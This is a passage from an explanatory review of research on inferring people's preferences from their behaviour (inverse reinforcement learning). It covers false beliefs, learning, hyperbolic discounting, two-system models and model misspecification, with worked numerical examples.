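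Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. Their play best fit the beliefs of someone who thought the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers' software used these beliefs to work out where a player expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action that would bring the craft closest to that point in the real game. With this help, people landed successfully much more often. Their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

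The improvement doesn't prove that the players had false beliefs. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would help someone who understood the game perfectly but reacted slowly. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too demanding.

The method also assumes that people's beliefs don't change while the observer watches. That may be reasonable for someone who still finds a machine confusing after some practice. But someone who wanted the cup and sees the cart go to the book will probably press the other button next time.

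### People who are still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from people who are still finding out what they like. Someone new to films may try several genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. The observer sees which films they choose, but not how much they enjoy them.

The observer has to assume something about how the person learns. One option is a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss from not always choosing the best action shrinks towards zero. Formally, if $a^*$ is the best action and $a_t$ the person's choice at time $t$, then

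$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[R(a^*) - R(a_t)\big] \le f(T)$$

for some $f(T)$ that grows more slowly than $T$. If $f(T)$ is $\sqrt{T}$, for instance, the person loses at most 10 over 100 choices and at most 100 over 10,000, so the average loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

The other possibility is a learner who converges to a Boltzmann policy. This person estimates the reward of each option $a$ and chooses it with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \hat R_t(a)}$, where $\hat R_t(a)$ is the estimate at time $t$. The estimates become accurate, but β stays the same, so the person still sometimes chooses worse options.

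The table shows what Abdel Sadek and colleagues established for each learner. "Possible" means that some method's average error falls towards zero as the observer sees more choices, and "impossible" means that no method can guarantee this.

| What the observer wants to learn | No-regret learner | Learner converging to a Boltzmann policy |
|---|---|---|
| Which action is best | Possible | Conjectured |
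| How a Boltzmann chooser with the true rewards would behave | Impossible | Conjectured |
| How much each action is worth | Impossible | Possible |

An observer can learn a no-regret learner's best action by always guessing that it is the learner's most recent choice. Each guess is exactly as bad as the choice it copies, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guesses lose at most $1 + f(T)$ in total. The extra 1 covers the first guess, when there is no earlier choice to copy.

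Suppose a viewer always picks thrillers over comedies. An observer can't tell whether thrillers are worth 1 to the viewer and comedies 0, or both are worth 0.5, because the viewer behaves identically and has no regret in either case. Any estimate of a thriller's value will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases, however many choices the observer sees. The observer can therefore recommend a thriller, but can't tell how disappointed the viewer would be with a comedy.

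A Boltzmann learner still chooses comedies occasionally. The observer can therefore estimate the difference in reward from how often the person has chosen each option, as with the commuter who usually takes the bus.

Suppose β is 1 and a viewer, once they know their own taste, picks thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent. The true difference between thrillers and documentaries is log 6, or 1.79. If the viewer watched ten films of each kind before finding out what they liked, the observer will estimate the difference at about 1.12 after 100 films. After 1,000 films the estimate will be about 1.71, because the early experiments make up a smaller share of the total.

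This estimate requires the observer to know β and the person to have tried every option at least once. The guarantee weakens when the person chooses some options very rarely. The estimate determines the values only up to a constant, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix by assuming that the rewards add up to a known total.

An observer can learn the values of a Boltzmann learner's actions, and when there is only one situation, this gives a weak guarantee about the best action. If every estimated reward is within 0.1 of the truth, the action that looks best is at most 0.2 worse than the one that is best. A stronger bound, which doesn't get worse when some options are rare, is still only a conjecture.

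Both learner models assume that people eventually stop making mistakes caused by not knowing what they like, but people's choices can't confirm this. A viewer who dislikes the first documentary they see may never watch another, even if they would have loved most of them. An observer who mistakes this viewer for a no-regret learner will conclude that they prefer thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their Boltzmann learner doesn't capture bounded rationality either, since a perfect Boltzmann chooser would need perfect estimates of the rewards.

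## Choices that conflict with a person's own plans

People who know all the relevant facts can still abandon their own plans. Someone may decide in the evening to get up early, then decide in the morning to stay in bed, without learning anything overnight. An observer who sees both decisions has evidence for two opposite preferences.

The standard model that Rawat and Rust survey can't explain this change of mind. It multiplies a reward that is $d$ steps away by $\gamma^d$, with the same γ throughout. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies it by

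$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

instead, where a larger $k$ means more impatience. Suppose $k$ is 1, and a person can have either 10 at time 2 or 15 at time 3. Seen from time 0, the 10 is worth 10/3, or 3.33, and the 15 is worth 15/4, or 3.75, so the person plans to wait for the 15. At time 2, the 10 is available immediately and worth its full amount, while the 15 is still one step away and worth 7.5. The person takes the 10.

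With a constant γ, the later reward is worth 1.5γ times as much as the earlier one at both times. Planning to wait requires a γ above 2/3, and giving in requires a γ below 2/3, so an observer who assumes a constant γ has to treat one of the two decisions as an error. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals, a result that goes back to Robert Strotz in 1955. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

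Impatience is different from a limit on planning, although Kim and colleagues note that earlier work on IRL used the discount rate to represent planning depth. Someone who ignores rewards more than two steps away can also reverse their plans, but in the opposite direction. At time 0 they plan to take the 10, because the 15 is out of range. At time 1 both rewards are in range, and they decide to wait for the 15.

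### Foreseeing the reversal

An impatient person's choices depend on whether they expect to change their mind. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and its benefits a step after that are worth 30. Going home is worth 0. With $k = 1$, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. But once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

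A naive person does not foresee this reversal, so they buy the membership and then never exercise. A sophisticated person foresees it and doesn't buy the membership, since they would waste the fee. Skalse and Abate also describe a resolute person, who joins and exercises because they follow their original plan even after their preferences change. All three have the same reward function and the same discounting. An observer who sees the sophisticated person turn down the membership could easily conclude that they don't care about fitness.

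### Walks past a doughnut shop

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) model both kinds of person so that an observer can infer their preferences from their behaviour. In their example, people look for lunch in a small neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of the same doughnut shop. Alice sets out for the café by the shortest route, which passes one of the doughnut shops, and ends up eating doughnuts instead. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids this shop.

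Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be pleasant at first and unpleasant afterwards. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, a meal at the café is worth 15 on arrival, and $k$ is 1. The table shows the value of each plan at the start of the walk.

| Plan | Steps to arrival | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 5 | 0.52 |
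| Second doughnut shop | 6 | 0.43 |
| Café by the direct route | 8 | 1.67 |
| Café by the detour | 9 | 1.50 |

If Alice is naive, she chooses the direct route to the café. At the door of the second doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 15/3 = 5, so she goes into the shop. If Beth is sophisticated, she knows that the direct route would end at the doughnut shop and be worth only 0.43, so she takes the detour.

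In simplified notation, the model values an action $a$ that the person would take after a delay of $d$ as

$$V_d(s,a) = \frac{R(s,a)}{1+kd} + E\big[V_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

where $a'$ is what the person expects to do next. A naive person expects to choose $a'$ with the discounting they have now, at delay $d+1$. A sophisticated person knows that the delay will be 0 when the time comes to choose. Both use the Boltzmann rule for the choice in front of them.

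The observer considers many combinations of rewards, beliefs about which shops are open, impatience $k$, noise, and type of person (naive, sophisticated or consistent). After seeing the person walk, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination. Its conclusions differ from those of an observer that assumes the person has full knowledge and consistent preferences.

| Observed behaviour | Assuming full knowledge and consistency | Allowing for false beliefs and inconsistency |
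|---|---|---|
| Alice's walk | She made random errors | She is naive and somewhat prefers the café, she didn't know the nearer doughnut shop was open, she likes the second one better, or she made random errors |
| Beth's walk, with the noodle shop closed | She made random errors | She avoided temptation, she wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, or she made random errors |
| Someone eats doughnuts twice and at the café once | They prefer doughnuts, and the café was an error | They prefer the café, with probability 0.59 |

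If Alice is naive and knows the neighbourhood, her walk leaves only a narrow range of possible preferences. She must value the café more than a doughnut, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist the doughnut at the shop door. In the last case, the person took the same detour as Beth when they visited the café. Avoiding the doughnut shop is evidence that it tempts them, so the model can infer that they prefer the café even though they ate there less often.

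Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations for Alice's or Beth's walk after seeing two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In another experiment, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without seeing any earlier walks. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains these walks only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

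Finally, 50 people saw the person who ate doughnuts twice and at the café once, and 54 per cent of them said that this person preferred the café. The closeness of this figure to the model's 0.59 is weak evidence for the model, because 0.59 is a probability rather than a share of judges, and with so few judges 54 per cent is hardly distinguishable from an even split. The result is better evidence that people don't simply count choices, since counting would have led them all to answer "doughnuts". Like the dots in Baker and colleagues' maze, the walkers had no real preferences to check the answers against, and Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard than human judgment.

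Their model also assumes that people don't change how they decide, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out. A naive person who has given in at the doughnut shop every day for a week may learn to take Beth's route. An observer who assumed no such change would then have to explain both routes with a single way of planning.

### A short-sighted and a far-sighted system

Hyperbolic discounting describes one person whose priorities change over time. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, instead models two systems that are present throughout. System 1 is fast, automatic and short-sighted, and system 2 is slow, deliberate and far-sighted. Each has its own reward function and discount factor. System 2 can override system 1, but this takes effort in proportion to how much reward system 1 loses:

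$$V(a) = r_2(a) - \psi\,\big[r_1(a^*) - r_1(a)\big]$$

Here $a^*$ is the action that system 1 favours and ψ is how hard self-control is.

In Peysakhovich's example, a dieter chooses between a doughnut, worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, and a kale smoothie, worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. The doughnut is worth −1 overall and the kale is worth 1 − ψ, where ψ is the weight on system 1's loss, so the dieter picks kale only if ψ is at most 2. If the dieter chooses today what to eat tomorrow, system 1's loss shrinks more than system 2's gain, and self-control becomes easier. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the dieter picks tomorrow's kale if ψ is at most 3.3. Someone with a ψ of 3 will therefore eat a doughnut today and order kale for tomorrow.

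Peysakhovich simulated such people walking around a grid that contained a doughnut and a kale smoothie. Those who started close to the doughnut ate it, while others detoured around it to reach the kale. Ordinary IRL inferred from these walks that the person liked doughnuts, even with plenty of data and the true discount factors, because it could account for anyone eating a doughnut only by giving doughnuts a positive reward. An assistant that relied on this inference would offer the person a doughnut rather than nothing, which would leave them worse off by system 2's standard.

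When IRL included both systems, it correctly learned that only system 1 liked doughnuts. The inference was wrong again when system 1 anticipated that system 2 would override it later but the observer assumed that it didn't. The opposite error still gave the right order of preferences. All of these people were simulated, and Peysakhovich leaves open which version describes real people.

An observer can separate the two reward functions by comparing choices about today with choices about tomorrow, but only because the systems discount differently. When system 1 anticipates being overridden, the person's choices maximise $V_2 + \psi V_1$, the sum of the two systems' long-run values with system 1's weighted by ψ. If both systems had the same discount factor, this sum would be the value of a single reward function, $r_2 + \psi r_1$, and an observer could not divide it into two parts.

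### When more use means less benefit

Online platforms make this kind of inference when they treat time spent as a sign that users are getting what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away. In their model, the platform is designed only to benefit its users, but it can measure only how long they stay.

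Each item on the platform gives system 2 an average value of $v$ while the user is still interested, and uses up time worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, it wants to leave, but with probability $p$ each item appeals to system 1 and the user automatically goes on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's moreishness. The average length of a session, in items, is

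$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the average benefit, judged by system 2, is

$$\frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the benefit would be negative, a sophisticated system 2 doesn't open the platform. The table shows what happens when $v$ is 3 and $W$ is 1.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
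| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |
| Even more moreish | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same average session length, but the user gains from one change and loses from the other. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions leaves users with no benefit. Use grows with moreishness up to that setting, and any further increase makes users quit. But moreish content may also be more valuable to system 2, in which case use and benefit can rise together up to a point.

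More detailed records of session length don't solve the problem. Each session consists of a stretch governed by $p$ and a stretch governed by $q$, so swapping their values leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. The average benefit, however, is 8.5 when $q$ is 0.8 and $p$ is 0.6, and only 1 when the values are swapped.

Asking users how satisfied they were with their sessions can distinguish the two cases. In the first, satisfaction rises with session length, while in the second it eventually falls, because long sessions are mostly ones that system 2 wanted to end. This result comes from a simple theoretical model and assumes that users report system 2's view when they answer.

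### What an observer can recover

Suppose an observer knows that a person discounts hyperbolically, whether they are naive or sophisticated, the values of $k$ and β, and what they would do in every situation. This is far more than Evans and colleagues' observer knew. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who knows all this can recover the differences in value between the actions in each situation, as the person sees them at that moment. But these differences aren't enough to work out what the person would do if they discounted differently.

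For example, one person gains 30 from having exercised at the gym, while another enjoys owning a membership, dislikes exercise and gets no later benefit from it.

| | Buying | Exercising | Later benefit | Best plan without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | Buy and exercise |
| Likes being a member | 1 | −1 | 0 | Buy and go home |

If both are naive and $k$ is 1, buying is worth 1 to each of them at the start, and exercising is worth −1 to each once they have joined. They behave identically, including how often they make random errors. But if they were patient, only the first would exercise, so an assistant meant to help them follow their long-run interests would have to treat them differently.

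With exponential discounting and a known γ, the remaining ambiguity never affects which policy is best for that γ. With hyperbolic discounting, Skalse and Abate show that it does in nearly all environments, unless the γ used to judge the person equals the discount that person applies to the next step. Skalse and Abate prove that a second reward function exists, but not that it is plausible. The observer could rule out the person who likes being a member as too strange, but that would require a normative assumption. The observer could also offer a contract that forces members to exercise. The naive person who wants to be fit wouldn't mind it, since they expect to exercise anyway, but the person who likes being a member would pay to avoid it.

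### Impatience as a preference

The person who goes into the doughnut shop may say they want a doughnut now more than a meal later. The hyperbolic formula gives no reason to favour the plan they had at the start of the walk over their choice at the door. Skalse and Abate accept that once preferences reverse, there is no longer a clear sense in which one policy is better than another. Economists also normally treat a constant discount factor as part of what a person wants, however impatient it makes them.

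The two-system models avoid this problem by assuming that system 2's rewards are the person's true ones. Peysakhovich notes that the models give a clear standard of benefit if this assumption holds, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption. If they had counted system 1's enjoyment as a benefit, some of the harm from moreish content would disappear.

One reply is that people act against their own impatience. Peysakhovich gives the example of paying a personal trainer to force you out of bed at 6 a.m., which someone with consistent preferences would never do. Hiring the trainer is good evidence that the person's preferences conflict, and of which one they favour in advance. But at 6 a.m. the same person might pay the trainer to go away. Failing to hire a trainer doesn't show that someone endorses their impatience either, because a naive person, who doesn't foresee being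 impatient, sees no need for one.

Regret after a choice is evidence that the choice was a mistake. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and who views their smoking as regrettable. If this person objects to smoking both before and after each cigarette, and favours it only when tempted, the smoking is more likely to be a mistake. However, people can also regret a pleasure just because it is over and only the harm remains.

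Some choices are mistakes whether the person's real preference is the plan or the impulse. The naive person who wants to be fit pays for a gym membership and gets nothing for it, which is worse than going straight home by the standards they had at the time. If Alice was going to eat a doughnut anyway, she should have gone to the nearer shop. Both made a false prediction about their own behaviour, and an assistant could correct it without deciding whether they ought to exercise or eat at the café. The sophisticated person who never joins the gym has made no false prediction, so an observer can call that choice a mistake only by assuming that the long-run plan is what the person really wants.

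## What goes wrong when the model of the person is wrong

A person may be short-sighted, forgetful and inattentive at once, and no model includes everything that affects their choices. Researchers call the difference between the assumed model and the real person misspecification. They usually look for it by checking the model's predictions, but Steinhardt and Evans pointed out in 2017 that a model can predict someone's actions very well and still be wrong about what they want.

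In one example, someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the correct goal but a small error elsewhere can do worse. If it wrongly expects the person to rest every seventh day, it predicts only 86 days correctly. A researcher who picked the more accurate model would pick the one with the wrong preference, and an assistant based on it would find the person more boring work.

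Closer observation may not expose the error. Steinhardt and Evans consider it reasonable to object that people who study for an exam probably study differently from people who study for fun, which more detailed data could reveal. But they point out that, in the history of language modelling, models that ignored grammatical structure predicted text better than models that included it.

They also simulated someone who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. A perfectly rational person would do it immediately or not at all. After the person had waited six days, an observer who allowed only for random errors was very confident that the task wasn't worth the effort to them. When the person finally did it, the observer attributed their behaviour to a high rate of random error and went back to roughly its original estimate of how much the task mattered.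 An observer who also considered hyperbolic discounting never became confident that the person didn't care.

### Eight biases from one equation

Chan and colleagues studied how much harm a wrong model does by changing one part of a perfect planner at a time. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation in terms of the situations that can follow it:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

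To solve the equation, a planner starts by guessing a value for every situation, such as zero. It puts these guesses into the right-hand side to compute better values, and repeats this until the values stop changing. The best action in each situation is the one that gives the maximum. Each bias changes one part of this calculation.

| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| max | Average over actions, weighted towards better ones | Random errors (the Boltzmann model) |
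| $P$ | Raise each probability to the power $n$ and rescale | Overestimating one's control if $n$ is above 1, underestimating it if $n$ is below 1 |
| $P$ | Multiply each probability by $e^{\omega(R+\gamma V)}$ and rescale | Optimism if ω is positive, pessimism if it is negative |
| $R$ | Use $\log(1+R)$ for gains and $-c\log(1+\lvert R\rvert)$ for losses | Weighing losses and gains differently, as in Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory |
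| Sum of $R$ and $V$ | Take the larger of $R$ and a weighted average of $R$ and $V$ | Caring mostly about the most intense moment |
| γ | Use a smaller γ | Short-sightedness |
| γ | Repeat the calculation only $h$ times, without discounting | Ignoring everything after $h$ steps |
| γ | Replace $R+\gamma V$ with $(R+V)/(1+kV)$ | Hyperbolic discounting |

If a step on ice goes as intended with probability 0.8, someone with $n = 2$ plans as if the probability were 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

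### Biases that help the observer

The main test used 20 randomly generated MDPs, each with 10 situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias at various strengths, and an observer who knew the exact bias applied Bayes' rule to up to 30 of their actions. They scored the observer by log loss, $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the observer finally gives to the true reward function. Lower scores are better, and treating all 64 reward functions as equally likely scores log 64, or 4.16.

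Chan and colleagues found that every bias except the one from prospect theory had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than from a perfectly rational person. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. With 30 actions, the observer learned most from people with a certain degree of optimism, then from people who greatly underestimated their control ($n = 0.1$). These were the best of many settings, and the extreme ones often made inference worse, so the result does not show that biases usually help an observer.

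In one driving simulation, a driver's preferences are easier to infer when the driver plans fewer steps ahead. The driver wants to keep up their speed while merging into a lane with two slower cars, and four versions of the driver differ in how much they care about speed. If they plan seven steps ahead, all four merge between the two cars, so an observer can't tell them apart. If they plan only three or five steps ahead, those who care enough about speed leave the road to overtake the car in front, while the others still merge between the two cars. The typical probability the observer gave to the driver's true preference was 50 per cent for three steps, 44 per cent for five, and 25 per cent for seven, which is the same as guessing.

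Chan and colleagues explain this with mutual information, which measures how much a policy reduces uncertainty about the reward function:

$$I(R;\pi) = H(R) - H(R \mid \pi)$$

Here $H(R)$ is the observer's uncertainty before seeing the policy and $H(R \mid \pi)$ is what remains afterwards. If every reward function leads to the same policy, the two are equal and the observer learns nothing.

An observer can learn more from a Boltzmann chooser than from a perfect one, because a Boltzmann chooser makes fewer mistakes as the difference in value between the options grows. If one option is worth 1, 2 or 3 and the other is worth nothing, a perfect chooser takes the valuable option every time, while a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes it 73, 88 or 95 per cent of the time.

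### Assuming the wrong bias

Chan and colleagues then had the observer treat everyone as a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10. This assumption worsened the observer's inferences far more than switching between any two biases had when the observer knew the bias. In some cases, the observer would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior.

Evidence can leave an observer worse off than no evidence if it makes them confident of something false. In one grid, a small reward is close to the person and a larger one is further away. A person who looks only four steps ahead goes to the small reward because they don't see the larger one. An observer who assumes the person saw both will infer that they don't value the larger reward much more. Standard IRL makes a similar mistake when it infers that a driver who hits ice through inattention likes driving on ice.

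Observers with a roughly correct model of the bias did much better. In many cases, those who knew the type of bias but not its strength inferred rewards better than those who assumed the Boltzmann model. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness also did less harm than assuming the Boltzmann model, both when the observer assumed a small γ for a person who ignored everything after a certain step and in the reverse case. However, observers needed a precise model to learn more than they could from a perfectly rational person.

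All these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues reasonably explain that nobody knows a real person's reward function, so nobody could have checked the observer's answers. But each simulated person had exactly one bias, in a form the researchers had written down. Getting the type of bias roughly right is probably much harder for a real person with several biases at once.

### Options the person never considered

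An observer can also be wrong about which options someone had. The Boltzmann formula compares the option a person took with all the others open to them, so the observer has to list the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also sells a cheaper pack with more peanuts.

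Suppose an observer thinks the shopper saw both packs. With β = 1 and a difference in value of 1, each purchase of the flashy pack multiplies the observer's odds that the shopper likes the packaging by 2.7, and ten purchases multiply them by about 22,000. But if the shopper saw only the flashy pack, they would have bought it whether or not they liked the packaging, so the purchases are no evidence of whether they like it.

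Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in grids where a person demonstrates a route to a robot. They gave the person and the robot different random lists of possible routes. The errors were usually harmless because the robot still ended up with an equally good plan. They also proved that the errors cancel out on average if the person would choose the same route from either list and each list is as likely to go to the person as to the robot, because swapping the lists turns any loss into an equal gain.

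The worst results came when each list contained routes missing from the other and only the robot's list included the best route. A person who can't choose the best route may have to demonstrate one of the worst on the robot's list. The robot then assumes they rejected all the better ones, and can infer nearly the opposite of what they want.

A natural misunderstanding can also mislead the robot. Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who takes the word "goal" to mean that every demonstration must end there, although the robot treats reaching the goal as only one consideration among several. The person's best route to the goal is long and crosses lava. The robot's model of the person's options also includes a route that avoids the lava without reaching the goal. The robot therefore treats that route as one the person considered and rejected, and learns a very inaccurate reward function.

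Some errors of this kind are easy to detect. If the person does something that isn't on the robot's list, the list must be wrong, and the robot can switch to a safe default.

### How accurate a model needs to be

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that it can, and gives conditions under which it can't.

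Hong and colleagues' pessimistic theorem is about choices from a continuous range, such as dial positions between 0 and 1. Suppose someone wants the dial near 0 but is also strongly attracted to an extremely narrow range of positions around 1. Because the range is so narrow, they hardly ever choose from it, and a model without this quirk describes their behaviour almost perfectly. But if the only choice the observer sees falls in that range, the observer will infer that the person wants the dial near 1. Hong and colleagues show that a quirk like this can mislead an observer for any data and any assumed model, however closely the model matches the person. The quirk has to coincide exactly with the observed choices, which they consider unlikely in practice.

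The optimistic theorem measures a model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an action's true probability and the probability in the model. If someone turns left 73 per cent of the time and the model predicts 70 per cent, the divergence is about 0.002. Let θ* be the numbers that describe the person's true reward function and θ̂ the observer's estimate of them. Then

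$$E\,\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \hat\pi)\big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the person's policy and $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the model predicts for someone with the true reward function.

The constant $c$ describes how quickly the model's fit to people's choices worsens as the reward function moves away from the best-fitting estimate. If the model is nearly accurate, the true reward function fits almost as well as the estimate. If the fit also worsens quickly, the true reward function must be close to the estimate. The theorem requires $c$ to be above zero, a condition called strong log-concavity.

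The guarantee is weak when $c$ is small. Suppose a Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 chooses between an option worth θ and one worth nothing, where θ could be anything from 0 to 5. At θ = 5 they take the better option 99.3 per cent of the time, so their choices hardly change with small changes in θ, and $c$ is less than 0.007. Even with a divergence of only 0.01, the guarantee then allows the estimate of θ to be wrong by 1.7.

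In other cases the condition fails entirely. Suppose a person can either go up and take one of two rewards, worth θ and 10 − θ, or go elsewhere for a reward worth 6. Going up is best if θ is below 4 or above 6. Someone who usually goes up could therefore have a low θ or a high one, and a small change in how often they go up could move the best estimate from one to the other.

Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in simple grids and in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues used. When they gave simulated players false beliefs or made them short-sighted, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model. They then had an observer infer where ten real players were trying to land. These players tended to crash because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The observer's model of them started as a near-perfect player, and the researchers gradually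 mixed in a neural network trained to imitate the real ones. As they did, the estimate of the landing place steadily improved, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the estimate.

This result is encouraging, but the task was easy in two ways. The observer knew everything about the reward except one number, the position of the landing pad. The researchers also improved the observer's model by mixing in the policy that had produced the data, which nobody could do with a person whose policy is unknown.

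### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how a person can differ from each standard model before the inferred preferences become wrong. The observer assumes that the person uses a planner $f$, but the person's real planner is $g$. With unlimited data, the observer infers a reward function $\hat R$ for which $f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward function. The model passes if $\hat R$ always has the same best policies as $R^*$. A stricter test requires $\hat R$ to rank all policies in the same order as $R^*$.

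| Assumed planner | When the best policies are right | When the whole ranking is right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | Only if the person is a perfect planner | Never |
| Boltzmann | If the person sometimes takes every action, but takes the best ones most often | If the person is a Boltzmann chooser with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy (the 2010 form of maximum-entropy IRL) | No simple description | If the person fits the model with any weight on randomness |

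An observer using the Boltzmann model can therefore pass the easier test even when the model is wrong about the person. Suppose someone takes the best of three routes 60 per cent of the time, the next best 30 per cent and the worst 10 per cent, regardless of how much better one route is than another. The observer will misjudge the differences between the routes but still identify the best one. This works only when mistakes are less common than the right choice. If the person at the station prefers exit B but usually takes A because they search too little, the observer will wrongly infer that they prefer A.

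With unlimited data, a wrong β does no harm because it only multiplies all the rewards by the same number. The error matters more when feedback is scarce, as in Ghosal and colleagues' tests.

None of the three models tolerates an error about the discount factor γ or about what actions lead to. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that an observer who is only slightly wrong about these can still be badly wrong about the person's preferences. In 2023, they had presumed that such an observer would be nearly right.

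They measure the distance $d$ between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Apart from some technical conditions, a model $f$ is ε-robust to a planner $g$ if

$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(R_1,R_2) \le \varepsilon$$

for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$. In other words, the inferred reward function is never further than ε from the true one.

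The theorem applies to any model $f_\gamma$ in which moving rewards between steps, such as from a bus ride to the exit that leads to the bus, doesn't change behaviour. If the discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ differ even slightly, then $f_{\gamma_1}$ is not ε-robust to $f_{\gamma_2}$ for any ε below 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next.

Suppose a person with a discount factor of γ = 0.90 can accept an offer that brings a loss now and a gain one step later, or refuse it and get nothing. They accept, and the offer is worth 0.5 to them. An observer who assumes γ = 0.91 could explain this with a loss of 90.5 and a gain of 100, since 0.91 × 100 − 90.5 = 0.5. But with the person's real γ, the same loss and gain make the offer worth 0.90 × 100 − 90.5 = −0.5. An assistant that later learned the right γ but kept the inferred rewards would refuse the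 offer on the person's behalf.

The example depends on a large cost and a large benefit that almost cancel. If both were around 1, an error of 0.01 in γ would change the offer's value by only about 0.01. But many important choices, such as studying or exercising, have large downsides now and large benefits later. Skalse and Abate also note that published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, so an observer can't expect to know γ to within 0.01. An error in the probability of each outcome causes the same problem when a lot depends on the outcome.

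They also prove that small errors in predicted behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards. If β is 1, someone who values A over B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone who values B over A by 0.01 chooses A 49.75 per cent of the time. An error of half a percentage point in the model can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The person would lose only 0.01 per choice from this mistake, but if their choices were so noisy that β was 0.01, the same percentages would reflect a difference in value of 1.

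### Worst cases and typical cases

Skalse and Abate's theorems are compatible with Hong and colleagues' optimistic one because they measure the difference between reward functions in different ways. Hong and colleagues measure how far apart the numbers in two reward functions are. Skalse and Abate object that this can be misleading, since doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing any preference. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are also close together, even though they favour opposite actions. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist.

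Skalse and Abate's own measure has the opposite weakness, since it depends only on the ranking, not on how much the person stands to lose. Their analysis is also worst-case, so a single pair of reward functions is enough for a model to fail. They note that such a model could still give good answers for most reward functions.

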